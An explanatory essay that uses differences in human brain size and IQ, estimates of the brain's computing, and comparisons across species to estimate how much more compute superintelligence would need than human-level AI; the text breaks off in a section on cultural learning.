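# What differences between human brains imply about the compute gap between human-level AI and superintelligence

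## The question, the units, and how much computing a brain does

Human brains differ from one another much less than human abilities do. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites research in which brain size among normal people varies at most about twofold, and neuron counts within a species vary by 10% to 50%. Average people and great scientists both fall within that range. Because such modest differences in hardware go with such large differences in ability, several writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that an AI at human level might need only modestly more computing to become a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. The compute gap is the factor by which its computing would have to grow.

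Differences between human brains are limited evidence of how much more computing power superintelligence would need than human-level AI. Brain size correlates only modestly with IQ, and the other things that make a great scientist, such as wiring, genes, schooling, obsession and luck, have no obvious equivalent in computing power. Forecasters still use this evidence because there is no superintelligence to measure.

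### Units for computing and for ability

A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition. FLOP measures the total arithmetic in a task, such as training an AI model, while FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations per second. These quantities vary so widely that forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Three OOMs are a factor of 1,000, and a doubling is about 0.3 OOMs.

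Raw training compute is a poor measure for comparisons over time, because researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same result with less arithmetic. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much computing older methods would have needed for the same performance. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) defines it as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software, and gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A developer could therefore cross a gap of 3 OOMs with 1,000 times as much arithmetic, or with 10 times as much arithmetic and algorithms 100 times as efficient.

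That multiplier can vary with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithms that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, one design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25, so its gain is about half an OOM larger at the larger scale. An error of that size from one invention is tolerable when estimating a gap of several OOMs, but the errors from many such inventions could add up.

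Ability is harder to put on a scale. The usual measure of spread in a population is the standard deviation (SD), and one SD of IQ is 15 points. Test-makers rank people by their raw scores, then assign IQs so that the ranking fits a bell curve centred on 100. An IQ of 130 therefore means scoring higher than about 98% of people, not being 30% more intelligent than average. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 145 to 160 are equal only because the test-makers built the scale that way, and they could stretch the upper end without changing anyone's rank. The scale would be partly justified if ability were the sum of many small independent causes, because ability would then follow a bell curve itself and equal steps in IQ would match equal differences in ability. IQ scores cannot confirm this assumption, because they are made to fit a bell curve however ability is distributed.

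Rankings also stop at the best person. On a perfect bell curve, about one person in a billion is at least 6 SDs above average, so the best of 8 billion people is a little over 6 SDs above average. A convenient number for superintelligence is another 6 SDs above that person, but there is nobody there to rank, so the number is best read as shorthand for covering the distance from the average person to the best a second time.

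### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Arguments about the compute gap tend to run together three distances:

- from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them;
- from the median person to the best person, which is the upper half of the human range;
- from the best person to superintelligence.

Davidson's 2023 report estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and he counts a task only if organisations could profitably hand it to an AI within a year of making that a priority. His best guess is about 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. The slides for a talk on the same work, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list the effect of brain size on intelligence first among the reasons to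 expect a small gap of 1 to 2 OOMs.

Davidson's brain-size argument starts from data suggesting that 10% more FLOP/s adds about 5 IQ points. A tenfold increase takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, so a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 points, or 8 SDs. He calls this extrapolating "heroically", and it does treat every IQ point as equal, far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them. He judges that 120 points would be enough to get from 20% of tasks to all of them.

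The training compute implied by a difference in brain size also depends on what training is compared to. If a bigger brain is like a bigger AI model, a tenfold increase in size might need a hundredfold increase in training compute, a gap of 2 OOMs, because larger models also need more data. If training is instead compared to the computing a brain does while a person grows up, a brain ten times bigger does ten times as much in the same number of years, and the gap is 1 OOM. Neither neuroscientists nor machine learning researchers have settled which comparison is right.

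Davidson ends up at 4 OOMs partly because of experience with AI. The language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might be needed, which comes to about 5 OOMs. Some tasks may also require training on problems that take weeks rather than seconds, which could push the gap above 5 OOMs. The evidence from brains still affects his range, because he finds gaps much above 5 OOMs hard to reconcile with how IQ scales with brain size in humans and chimpanzees.

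Explaining the report on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander identified its weak point. Unlike a person of low ability, an AI partway to human level is very good at some things and hopeless at others, and the number of tasks it can do depends heavily on that unevenness. AI could already write coherent, well-spelled essays, for example, which some less able people cannot. A comparison between people would suggest a very small gap, because less able people can perhaps do 20% of jobs and their brains differ from those of very able people by less than 1 OOM of computing. The unevenness of AI is a good reason not to apply the figure of 4 OOMs to the distance between the best person and superintelligence.

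Davidson distinguishes between the two. He estimates that going from AI that matches human professionals at nearly every task to AI that far surpasses them would probably take less than a year, but he doesn't estimate how much compute it would take. He reasons that AI at the professional level would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, at a time when software efficiency already doubles about once a year. If ten times the effort brought ten doublings in a year, effective compute would grow by 3 OOMs from software alone. Diminishing returns would reduce that, so the forecast is at best loose support for a gap of about 3 OOMs.

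"Human level" is ambiguous. An AI that does every job as well as a professional in that job already has a wider range of skills than any living person. The size of the compute gap also depends on whether the starting point is an AI equal to the median person or one equal to the best person, since only the first gap includes the compute needed to get from the median to the top of the human range.

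### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted it for forecasts of advanced AI. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his summary for Open Philanthropy, lists the results.

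| Method | How it works | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Count the signals between neurons and allow some arithmetic for each | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Find software that imitates one part of the brain, then scale up | 10^12 to 10^20 from the retina; about 3×10^17 at the high end from the visual cortex |
| Limit | Divide the brain's power use by the least energy that erasing a bit can take | About 7×10^21 as a ceiling |
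| Communication | Compare how fast brains and computers move information around | 10^14 or less, up to 3×10^17 |

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which starts with the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons. Each has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other cells, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, and Carlsmith assumes each neuron averages 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Many older estimates used 10 or 100, but one study he cites found that an average of even 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the spike rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

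In the simplest model, each arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per arrival in case details left out of that model matter, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He separately estimates 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron's "decision" whether to fire, which gives the same range across 10^11 neurons. He thinks learning probably fits within that range too, though he is less sure of that.

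The other methods serve mostly as checks. The retina shows why Carlsmith trusts the functional method less. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. It does much more, and neural networks that predict its output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain multiplies either figure by between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The limit method's upper bound is not certain, because the brain need not erase bits as a chip does. Carlsmith mentions the communication estimates but has not vetted them.

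He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. In a footnote, the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's 2023 work, calls 10^15 a standard median estimate, "to the extent that's a meaningful concept".

Carlsmith's caveats are substantial. He is a philosopher by training, calls the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations, and suspects that the experts he reached may lean towards low figures. Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but when he wrote they still could not build a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. At least one detailed model of a single neuron could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Speed alone is not sufficient, because a computer also needs memory, fast connections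 and the right software. Finally, he estimates how much computing would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum, since a better design than the brain's might need less.

### Where the absolute number matters

Comparing two people removes nearly all of this uncertainty. Suppose a brain's computing is *k* × *S*, where *S* is its number of synapses and *k* is the FLOP/s per synapse. The ratio between two brains is then *kS₁*/*kS₂*, or *S₁*/*S₂*, because *k* cancels. A brain with 10% more synapses does 10% more computing, or about 0.04 OOMs more, whether the average brain runs at 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP/s. If Carlsmith's central figure were wrong by a factor of 100, the number of IQ points per OOM of brain size would not change.

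This works only if *k* is the same in both brains. Larger brains might have sparser connections or slower firing, and then size would overstate their advantage. Carlsmith's report doesn't help here because he assumes that human brains are roughly similar at his level of precision. That is sensible for an estimate that spans 4 OOMs, since normal brains differ by at most about 0.3 OOMs, but it sets aside the differences needed to estimate a slope.

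The absolute number does matter when comparing a person with an AI. A person about 32 years old has lived 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, their brain has done 10^24 FLOP, the usual figure for lifetime learning compute, which is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns. Carlsmith's budget includes the brain's ability to learn new tasks, so the total accounts for learning, but it leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the brain at birth.

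On the AI side, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 FLOP of training compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further remark that many used "considerably less", and notes Anthropic's clarification that the total includes the later stages of training. This matters because the initial stage once made up 90% to 99% of training compute, but developers now rely much more on the later stages, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains. Vladimir Nesov replied to the LessWrong post that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

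So if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, a typical Claude model of 2026 took less than 100 human lifetimes of computing to train. That upper limit would be 10,000 lifetimes at the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, and one lifetime at the top.

The comparison still bears on older forecasts. Davidson's median estimate in 2023 was that training human-level AI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or a trillion lifetimes at the central figure. His number is in effective compute and Kaplan's is in raw FLOP, so better algorithms explain part of the gap between them. To explain all of it, algorithms would need to have become 10 billion times as efficient since 2020. Either AI is still a very long way from human level or Davidson's median was much too high, and the capabilities of 2026 models make the second far more likely.

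## Estimating the gap from differences between people

Comparing people gives an estimate of how much ability rises when a brain's computing grows by a given factor. The calculation needs only the spread of human brain sizes and the correlation between brain size and test scores. Forecasters usually put the standard deviation of brain size at 10% to 12%, or roughly 130 to 160 grams.

### The correlation between brain size and test scores

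A correlation of 0.25 means that people whose brains are 1 SD larger than average score, on average, 0.25 SDs (about 4 points) above the mean on IQ tests, with many exceptions. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann et al., 2022) combined 86 studies in which more than 26,000 people had a brain scan and took an intelligence test, and found a correlation of 0.24. Because earlier reviews had disagreed, it also repeated the analysis under many defensible choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of them were no higher than 0.26.

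The first MRI study, on healthy men, reported a correlation of 0.51. Later studies mostly found much lower correlations, and Pietschnig and colleagues think selective reporting still inflates the average somewhat. But the average may also be too low, because weak tests hide part of the relationship. One reanalysis, restricted to 1,758 healthy adults, found 0.31 and estimated that the best tests would give about 0.40.

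Using a single large sample avoids combining results from different scanners and tests. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* estimated general intelligence from four tests in a British health research project. This estimate had a correlation of 0.276 with brain volume in 18,426 people aged 44 to 81, according to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* reports that Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 adults, but they looked only at fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

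The correlation is therefore probably between 0.2 and 0.3. Squaring it shows that brain size is associated with 4% to 9% of the variation in scores.

### Neuron counts

Brain volume matters here only as a proxy for computation, and neuron count might be a better one. But counting neurons requires a dead brain, so the samples are small. Goriely (*Eighty-six billion and counting*, 2024) traces the standard figure of 86 billion neurons to the brains of four men. The only other count of whole human brains he found, of five elderly women, averaged 67 billion. The women's brain weights had no clear relation to their neuron counts, and the second lightest brain had the most neurons, but five brains are too few to tell whether weight and neuron count are related.

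Roberto Lent, whose group counted the women's brains, defended the standard figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) but recommended using it with caution. Another neuroscientist, Christopher von Bartheld, accepts that no two brains are alike but thinks rough ranges are justified, according to the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2026). For the compute gap, the spread between people matters more than this dispute, because the average cancels out when we compare two people.

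The best evidence on how much neuron counts vary between people comes from a study of 94 Danes aged 18 to 93. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports 14.7 to 32.0 billion neurons in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Within each lobe, neuron density varied between people with a standard deviation of 15% to 20%, nearly as much as the lobe's volume did. Two brains of the same size can therefore have quite different numbers of neurons. Some of that variation may be counting error, since the average neuron counts from three studies of the cortex listed in *The uniqueness of the human brain* range from 10 to 21 billion.

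### From a correlation to a rate

Suppose that one SD of brain size is 10%. Each SD then multiplies size by 1.1, so it takes 7.3 such steps to double a brain and 24 to make it ten times as large. If the correlation is 0.25, each step adds 0.25 SDs of ability. A doubling adds 1.8 SDs, and a tenfold increase adds 6 SDs, or 90 IQ points. For a correlation *r* and a spread *s*, the formula is:

SDs per OOM = *r* × log 10 / log(1 + *s*)

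Extra computing helps less on this estimate than a simple comparison of brain sizes would suggest. People 1 SD above average in ability have brains only about 2.5% larger than average, but most of their advantage comes from other things. Getting the whole SD from size alone would take a brain 4 SDs above average in size, or 46% larger. This calculation converts the other advantages into an equivalent increase in size, much as effective compute converts better algorithms into an equivalent increase in computing.

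Carl Shulman, a researcher who was then advising Open Philanthropy, did this calculation in a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He used a correlation of 0.25 and an SD of 10%, took a doubling to be about 8 SDs of size, and got 2 SDs of ability. He was answering Patel's question about why evolution hadn't made people smarter, not estimating the compute gap. He said that doubling the brain would raise its share of the body's energy use from 20% to 40%, a large increase for 2 SDs of ability when famine and disease killed so many people.

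*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses the same figure of about two SDs, or 30 IQ points, for each doubling of a person's lifetime learning compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase adds about 100 points, or 6.6 SDs, a little below the 8 SDs per OOM in Davidson's 2023 work. Davidson and Houlden use the rule to estimate how far AI software could improve on the brain. They reason that combining the best human gene variants might add more than 100 IQ points, so algorithmic improvements of that kind could be equivalent to 3 to 10 times as much compute.

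Ryan Greenblatt gives the most careful version of this estimate in a footnote to *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published in June 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He starts with a correlation of 0.3 between brain size and ability, and an SD of 12% for brain size. A tenfold increase in size is then 20 SDs, which corresponds to 6 SDs of ability. He then considers several changes to the estimate, each of which lowers the gain in ability per tenfold increase.

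| Assumption | Reasoning | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows in proportion to brain size | A bigger brain does more computing in the same number of years | 6 |
| A bigger brain is like a bigger AI model trained on more data | Ten times the size then takes 100 times the compute | 3 |
| Synapses grow faster than size, halfway between in proportion and with its square | Each neuron has more neurons to connect to | 5 |
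| Synapses grow with the square of size | The same, taken further | 3 |
| Part of the gain comes from extra computing while thinking | Ten times the training compute makes an AI only about 3 times as costly to run | 4 to 5 |

The figure of 5 SDs of ability for synapses looks like a mistake. Greenblatt calculates that a brain one SD (12%) bigger has 19% more synapses. At that rate, ten times the synapses corresponds to about 13 SDs of brain size, and multiplying by 0.3 gives about 4 SDs of ability.

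The 6 SDs between the best person and superintelligence would take 1 OOM of compute at 6 SDs per OOM, or 2 OOMs at 3 SDs per OOM. Shulman, Davidson and Houlden, and Greenblatt all rely on nearly the same two inputs, so their agreement is weak evidence for these estimates. Greenblatt also doesn't put much weight on evidence from brains. He bases his overall guess of about 1.2 SDs per OOM mainly on how AI systems have improved on exams, and he assumes that some of the compute goes into running more and faster copies.

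### Straight line or logarithm

All of these rates assume that ability rises with the logarithm of brain size, so that every tenfold increase adds the same number of SDs. A toy model by a LessWrong user, tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, assumes a straight line instead. It starts from the question of how much neuron counts would have to vary if nothing else made people differ in intelligence:

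1. The SD of cortical neuron counts is 10% to 17%, depending on the source, and tickybob takes 17%.
2. Brain volume accounts for 5% to 15% of the variation in test scores. Taking 5% implies a correlation of 0.22, the square root of 0.05.
3. To produce all of the variation, the SD of neuron counts would have to be 4.47 times as large (1 divided by 0.22), or 76%.
4. The most intelligent of 10 billion people would be about 6.5 SDs above average. That person would have 1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9 times the average number of neurons.
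5. A language model with 6 times as many parameters needs about 36 times as much training compute, or 1.5 OOMs.

So in this model, 1.5 OOMs are enough to get from the median person to a world-historical genius, slightly less than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. tickybob concludes that, on current trends, superintelligence would follow human-level AI within a few years.

The result depends on the addition in the fourth step, where each SD of ability adds 76% of an average brain. tickybob didn't try multiplying instead, but the same inputs allow it. One SD of ability is 4.47 SDs of neuron count, and each of those multiplies the count by 1.17. Since 1.17 to the power of 4.47 is almost exactly 2, each SD of ability requires doubling the neurons. Six and a half doublings give roughly 100 times the neurons, and squaring that for training compute gives 10,000 times, or 4 OOMs.

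The two curves differ even more beyond the best person. Another 6 SDs would take about half an OOM of training compute on the straight line and about 3.7 OOMs on the logarithmic curve. The logarithmic estimate is also more sensitive to the inputs. On the straight line, using 15% rather than 5% in the second step still gives about 4 times the neurons, which fits tickybob's remark that the choice hardly matters. On the logarithmic curve, it gives 14 times the neurons rather than 100.

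Measuring more people won't show which curve is right, because human brains are too similar in size. If the SD of brain size is 12% and the correlation is 0.25, someone with a brain 24% larger than average (2 SDs) should score 7.5 points above average on the straight line and 7.1 on the logarithmic curve. Nobody could detect that difference when more than 90% of the variation in scores is unrelated to size. No one has a brain ten times the average size, where the straight line predicts a score 19 SDs above average and the logarithmic curve predicts 5.

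The straight line in tickybob's model is doubtful because it implies that each SD below average removes 76% of an average brain. A person with an IQ of 80 would then have no neurons, yet about one person in ten scores below that. The relationship must therefore bend somewhere, though this doesn't prove that it is logarithmic above the average.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, uses test scores to argue for the logarithm. An AI's chance of passing a typical test rises from low to high over about 1 OOM of effective compute, and a person's chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly does so over about 50 IQ points. Equating the two gives 50 points, or 3.3 SDs, per OOM, with a range of 25 to 100 points. A commenter objected that people design AI tests so that models don't master them too quickly, and stop releasing tests that models have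 already mastered, so the shape of the curves may be weak evidence about intelligence. The objection seems right to me about the exact rate.

The post also notes that brain size varies far too little between people to explain a spread this wide, and suggests that differences in learning, or in the small share of neurons that do abstract thinking, explain the rest.

### Whether size causes the difference

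Each of these rates is calculated as if brain size caused the whole correlation, but part of it probably has other causes. Ageing shrinks brains and also lowers scores in other ways, and poor health could do the same. Greenblatt points out that people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and better built. These other causes would make the true rate lower than the formula gives. Ageing can't explain the whole correlation, because Pietschnig and colleagues also found it in children.

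Comparing siblings removes some of the other explanations for the link between brain size and intelligence. Lee and Morris (2025), who review genetic research on intelligence, give the example of mate choice. If intelligent people tend to have children with large-brained people, their children inherit genes for both traits, so the traits go together even if neither causes the other. But siblings inherit their parents' genes at random, so the child with the genes for a larger brain is no more likely to have the genes for higher intelligence.

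Siblings with larger brains tend to score higher on cognitive tests. After correction for measurement error, the correlation within families was 0.18 for brain volume in a sample of 1,022 people, and 0.19 for head circumference in a sample of 2,698. An earlier study, *brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, found essentially no correlation among 36 pairs of siblings, but a sample that small could easily miss a correlation of 0.18.

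With a correlation of 0.18, the formula gives about 4 SDs per OOM, and the distance from the best person to superintelligence becomes 1.5 OOMs. Even that may overstate the effect of brain size, since one sibling can inherit more harmful mutations than another, or have an illness the other didn't, and either could affect both brain size and intelligence.

Genes can also be used to test whether larger brains make people more intelligent. If they do, gene variants that enlarge the brain should also raise intelligence. Lee and Morris report that, in data from *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020), all 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction. Variants that raise intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because a gene can improve the brain in other ways, and only 62% of the 243 variants most strongly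 linked to intelligence affected volume in the same direction. Lee and Morris conclude that the link between volume and intelligence is probably causal. They add that the pattern weakens in larger studies, and suspect that volume stands in for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions.

The difference in brain size between men and women shows why the formula should not be applied mechanically. Walløe and colleagues report that men's brains are about 150 grams heavier on average. That is about 1 SD, so a correlation of 0.25 would predict a gap of about 4 IQ points, but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports very small or no differences in average intelligence. The likely explanation it gives is that other features of the brain's structure and connections compensate for size.

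If intelligence depends on neuron count rather than brain volume, the rate could be lower or higher. Neuron counts seem to vary more than volume does, so a tenfold increase in neurons is fewer SDs of neuron count, which lowers the rate. But if volume is only a rough guide to neuron count, intelligence must correlate more strongly with neuron count than with the volume measured in scans, which raises the rate. *Neuronal and non-neuronal scaling across brain regions* found that brain size explains about 29% of the variation in cell numbers in chickens, a correlation of 0.54. If the same were true of people, and volume affected intelligence only through neuron count, tickybob's correlation of 0.22 would become 0.42. This would raise the rate from 3.3 SDs per OOM of neurons back to about 6.

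Finally, a person with a larger brain does more computing every second but gets no more experience. The extra computing while thinking is a reason to lower the rate for training compute, as in Greenblatt's table entry of 4 to 5 SDs, but the lack of extra experience is a reason to raise it. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. A common rule for language models is to train on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. If synapses count as parameters, a brain would need 2 million times as much data as it gets. The rule may not apply to brains, but if it does, enlarging a brain without lengthening its education is a poor use of computing. An AI developer can increase both model size and data, and so should get at least as much from a tenfold increase in compute as a person would from a brain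 ten times as large. That counts against cutting the rate to 3 SDs per OOM merely because bigger AI models need more data.

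## Testing the estimate against other species

Human brains vary too little in size to show what a tenfold difference would do. The brains of other mammals differ in size by factors of thousands, so comparing species is the obvious way to check a rate of 3 to 6 SDs per OOM. This requires a measure of brain size that means the same thing in a mouse as in a person, and an estimate of how much more able people are than other animals. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has largely supplied the first, but nobody has a good measure of the difference in ability.

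### Counting neurons across species

*All brains are made of this* describes a method that Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent devised to count the cells in a whole brain. Researchers break up preserved tissue in a salty detergent solution, which destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei intact. They stir the nuclei evenly through a known volume of liquid, count the nuclei in small samples, and scale up to the full volume. A stain shows which nuclei came from neurons. The results are similar to those from the older method of counting cells in thin slices.

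Brain weight is a poor guide to neuron numbers across different groups of mammals. In a written discussion with Yudkowsky about what animal brains imply about AI, Shulman cited Herculano-Houzel's finding that brain mass grows with the number of neurons to the power of 1.6 in rodents but only 1.1 in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent's brain about 40 times as heavy, and a primate's about 13 times. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's 76 grams, yet the monkey has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex.

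The human brain follows the primate rule. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, it has the mass expected of a primate with that many neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere. Only the total number of neurons is remarkable. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that it is about three times the number in gorillas and orangutans. Herculano-Houzel therefore calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain.

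| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | About 75 million | About 14 million |
| Chimpanzee | Roughly 29 billion | Roughly 5 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5 to 6 billion |

The chimpanzee figures are estimated at a third of the human ones, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and neuron density is almost the same in primates of different sizes.

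Elephants show why total neuron counts are misleading. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found three times as many neurons in an elephant brain as in a human brain, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Shulman suggests that elephants need so many there to control their trunks. If intelligence rose with total neurons at the rate derived from people, the average elephant would have an IQ of about 145. Counting only neurons in the cortex puts elephants level with chimpanzees, which is much more plausible.

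Whales could still be a problem for cortical counts. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between estimates from brain slices, which had given some whales and dolphins more cortical neurons than people have, and counts of nuclei in related land mammals, which predict no more than a few billion.

Neuron counts are useful here only if a neuron does about as much computing in one species as in another. Energy use offers some support for this. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that the brains of rodents and primates, including humans, use about the same amount of energy per neuron, as measured by glucose and oxygen consumption. Since firing takes a lot of energy, neurons in small and large brains probably fire at similar average rates.

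### How far below people are chimpanzees?

The same calculation can be applied to other species. If one SD of human brain size is again 10%, tripling a brain takes about 12 SDs, so chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, are about 12 SDs below people in brain size. A human brain has about 1,100 times as many neurons as a mouse's, which is a difference of 74 SDs.

Multiplying these by a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 converts them into differences in ability. This puts mice 18 to 22 SDs below people but chimpanzees only 3 to 4 SDs below, equivalent to an IQ of about 40 to 55. Millions of people score in that range, and many of them can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do.

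So brain size at the human rate seems to explain only part of the difference. The size of the rest is a matter of judgement, because IQ tests rank people against other people and have no meaning for a chimpanzee. Suppose the true difference is 9 SDs, where an SD means the step from an average person to someone 1 SD above average. Several explanations could account for the 5 or 6 SDs that brain size doesn't explain, and they have different implications for the compute gap.

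The curve may be steeper between species than between people. When a person has an unusually large brain, its other features are still those that evolved to suit an average size, whereas a species that keeps large brains for a million years has time to adapt those features. If size accounts for all 9 SDs, the rate is 19 SDs per OOM, and an AI could go 6 SDs beyond the best person with about twice the compute.

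Measurement could also make the human rate too low. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* studied 19 mice and found that those with larger brains did not have more neurons, because mice with more cells had smaller ones on average. If people are at all similar, brain scans miss much of the variation in neuron numbers. But accounting for this barely changes the estimate for chimpanzees. With a spread of 17% for human neuron counts, chimpanzees are 7 SDs below people in neuron count. Multiplying by the hypothetical correlation of 0.42 from the previous section gives 3 SDs again.

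Better wiring could explain the difference without changing the human rate of 6 SDs per OOM. At that rate, a 9-SD difference is 1.5 OOMs of effective compute. Brain size supplies about 0.5 OOMs, and evolution would have supplied the other 1 OOM by improving the brain's algorithms. A longer childhood could account for part of that 1 OOM instead, since doubling the time to learn would add 0.3 OOMs, or nearly 2 SDs. Under either explanation, the estimate of 1 OOM from the best person to superintelligence still holds.

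Birds are some evidence against attributing most differences in intelligence to wiring. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* compares them with primates. The two lineages separated about 300 million years ago, before the mammalian cortex evolved, and their brains look very different, yet some birds are clever. AI Impacts suggests, speculatively, that workable brain designs may be fairly easy for evolution to find once an animal has enough neurons or energy. Shulman adds that birds and primates both have unusually many neurons for their brain size, which looks like a hardware improvement.

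### Why evolution stopped where it did

If bigger brains make animals more able, why do so few species have them? Shulman told Patel that for most animals the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. He emphasised the energy a brain uses and the risk of dying before learning becomes useful. If half of an animal's surviving young die every three months, half survive a childhood of 3 months, but only one in 1,024 survives a childhood of 30 months. The chance of surviving therefore falls exponentially as childhood gets longer, while an AI developer who trains a model for ten times as long pays only about ten times as much.

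Natural selection also acts on traits other than intelligence. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and selection most quickly removes those that most reduce survival and reproduction. Where malaria kills more people than poor planning does, mutations that weaken resistance to malaria disappear sooner than mutations that slightly impair the brain. When a gene variant spreads because it helps people resist disease or digest food, harmful variants near it on the chromosome can spread too.

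Shulman thinks our ancestors escaped this balance because language and tools made a large brain more useful. Other primates also invent techniques. Some use sticks to extract termites, and capuchins smash clams open with rocks. But they don't actively teach one another, so groups lose techniques about as fast as they invent them. Small human groups can also lose techniques, as isolated Tasmanians did with some of their fishing methods. Once our ancestors gained techniques faster than they lost them, populations grew, there was more to learn, and the benefits of a bigger brain outweighed its drawbacks.

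An animal without hands has less use for intelligence. Shulman guesses that being clever might bring elephants and orcas 4 to 10 times less reproductive benefit than it brings people. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person and has perhaps 12 to 16 times as much energy available, so a large brain should use a much smaller share of its energy. On these figures, lower benefits don't fully explain why elephants haven't evolved more cortex. Shulman leans towards explaining intelligence by brain size, experience and motivation, but concedes that "it's not cleanly and conclusively shown".

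In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes more of the human advantage to algorithms. He argues that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an ancestral brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, evolution should have taken much less than the roughly five million years it did.

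He still infers that larger brains were worth having. The brain uses 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work on 19%. If further thinking had little value, natural selection would favor the lower energy use and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he argues that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

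Yudkowsky says this comparison gives almost no numerical information about what a larger brain achieves with the same algorithms. It does show that getting from an ape to a human didn't take a hundredfold increase in hardware. But a fourfold increase is 0.6 OOMs, which fits a logarithmic curve if each OOM adds enough ability. He also thinks forecasting AI from computing power alone is pointless, because every improvement in algorithms changes what a given amount of hardware can do. Measuring effective compute partly answers that objection, but it can't be used to predict when researchers will find better algorithms.

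### Did culture do most of the work?

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people outdo other apes mainly because they learn from one another. Small children do about as well as chimpanzees of similar age on many tests of reasoning about objects and quantities, and their clear lead is in social learning. Intelligent adults stranded in an unfamiliar place often fail to find and prepare food that local people have eaten for generations.

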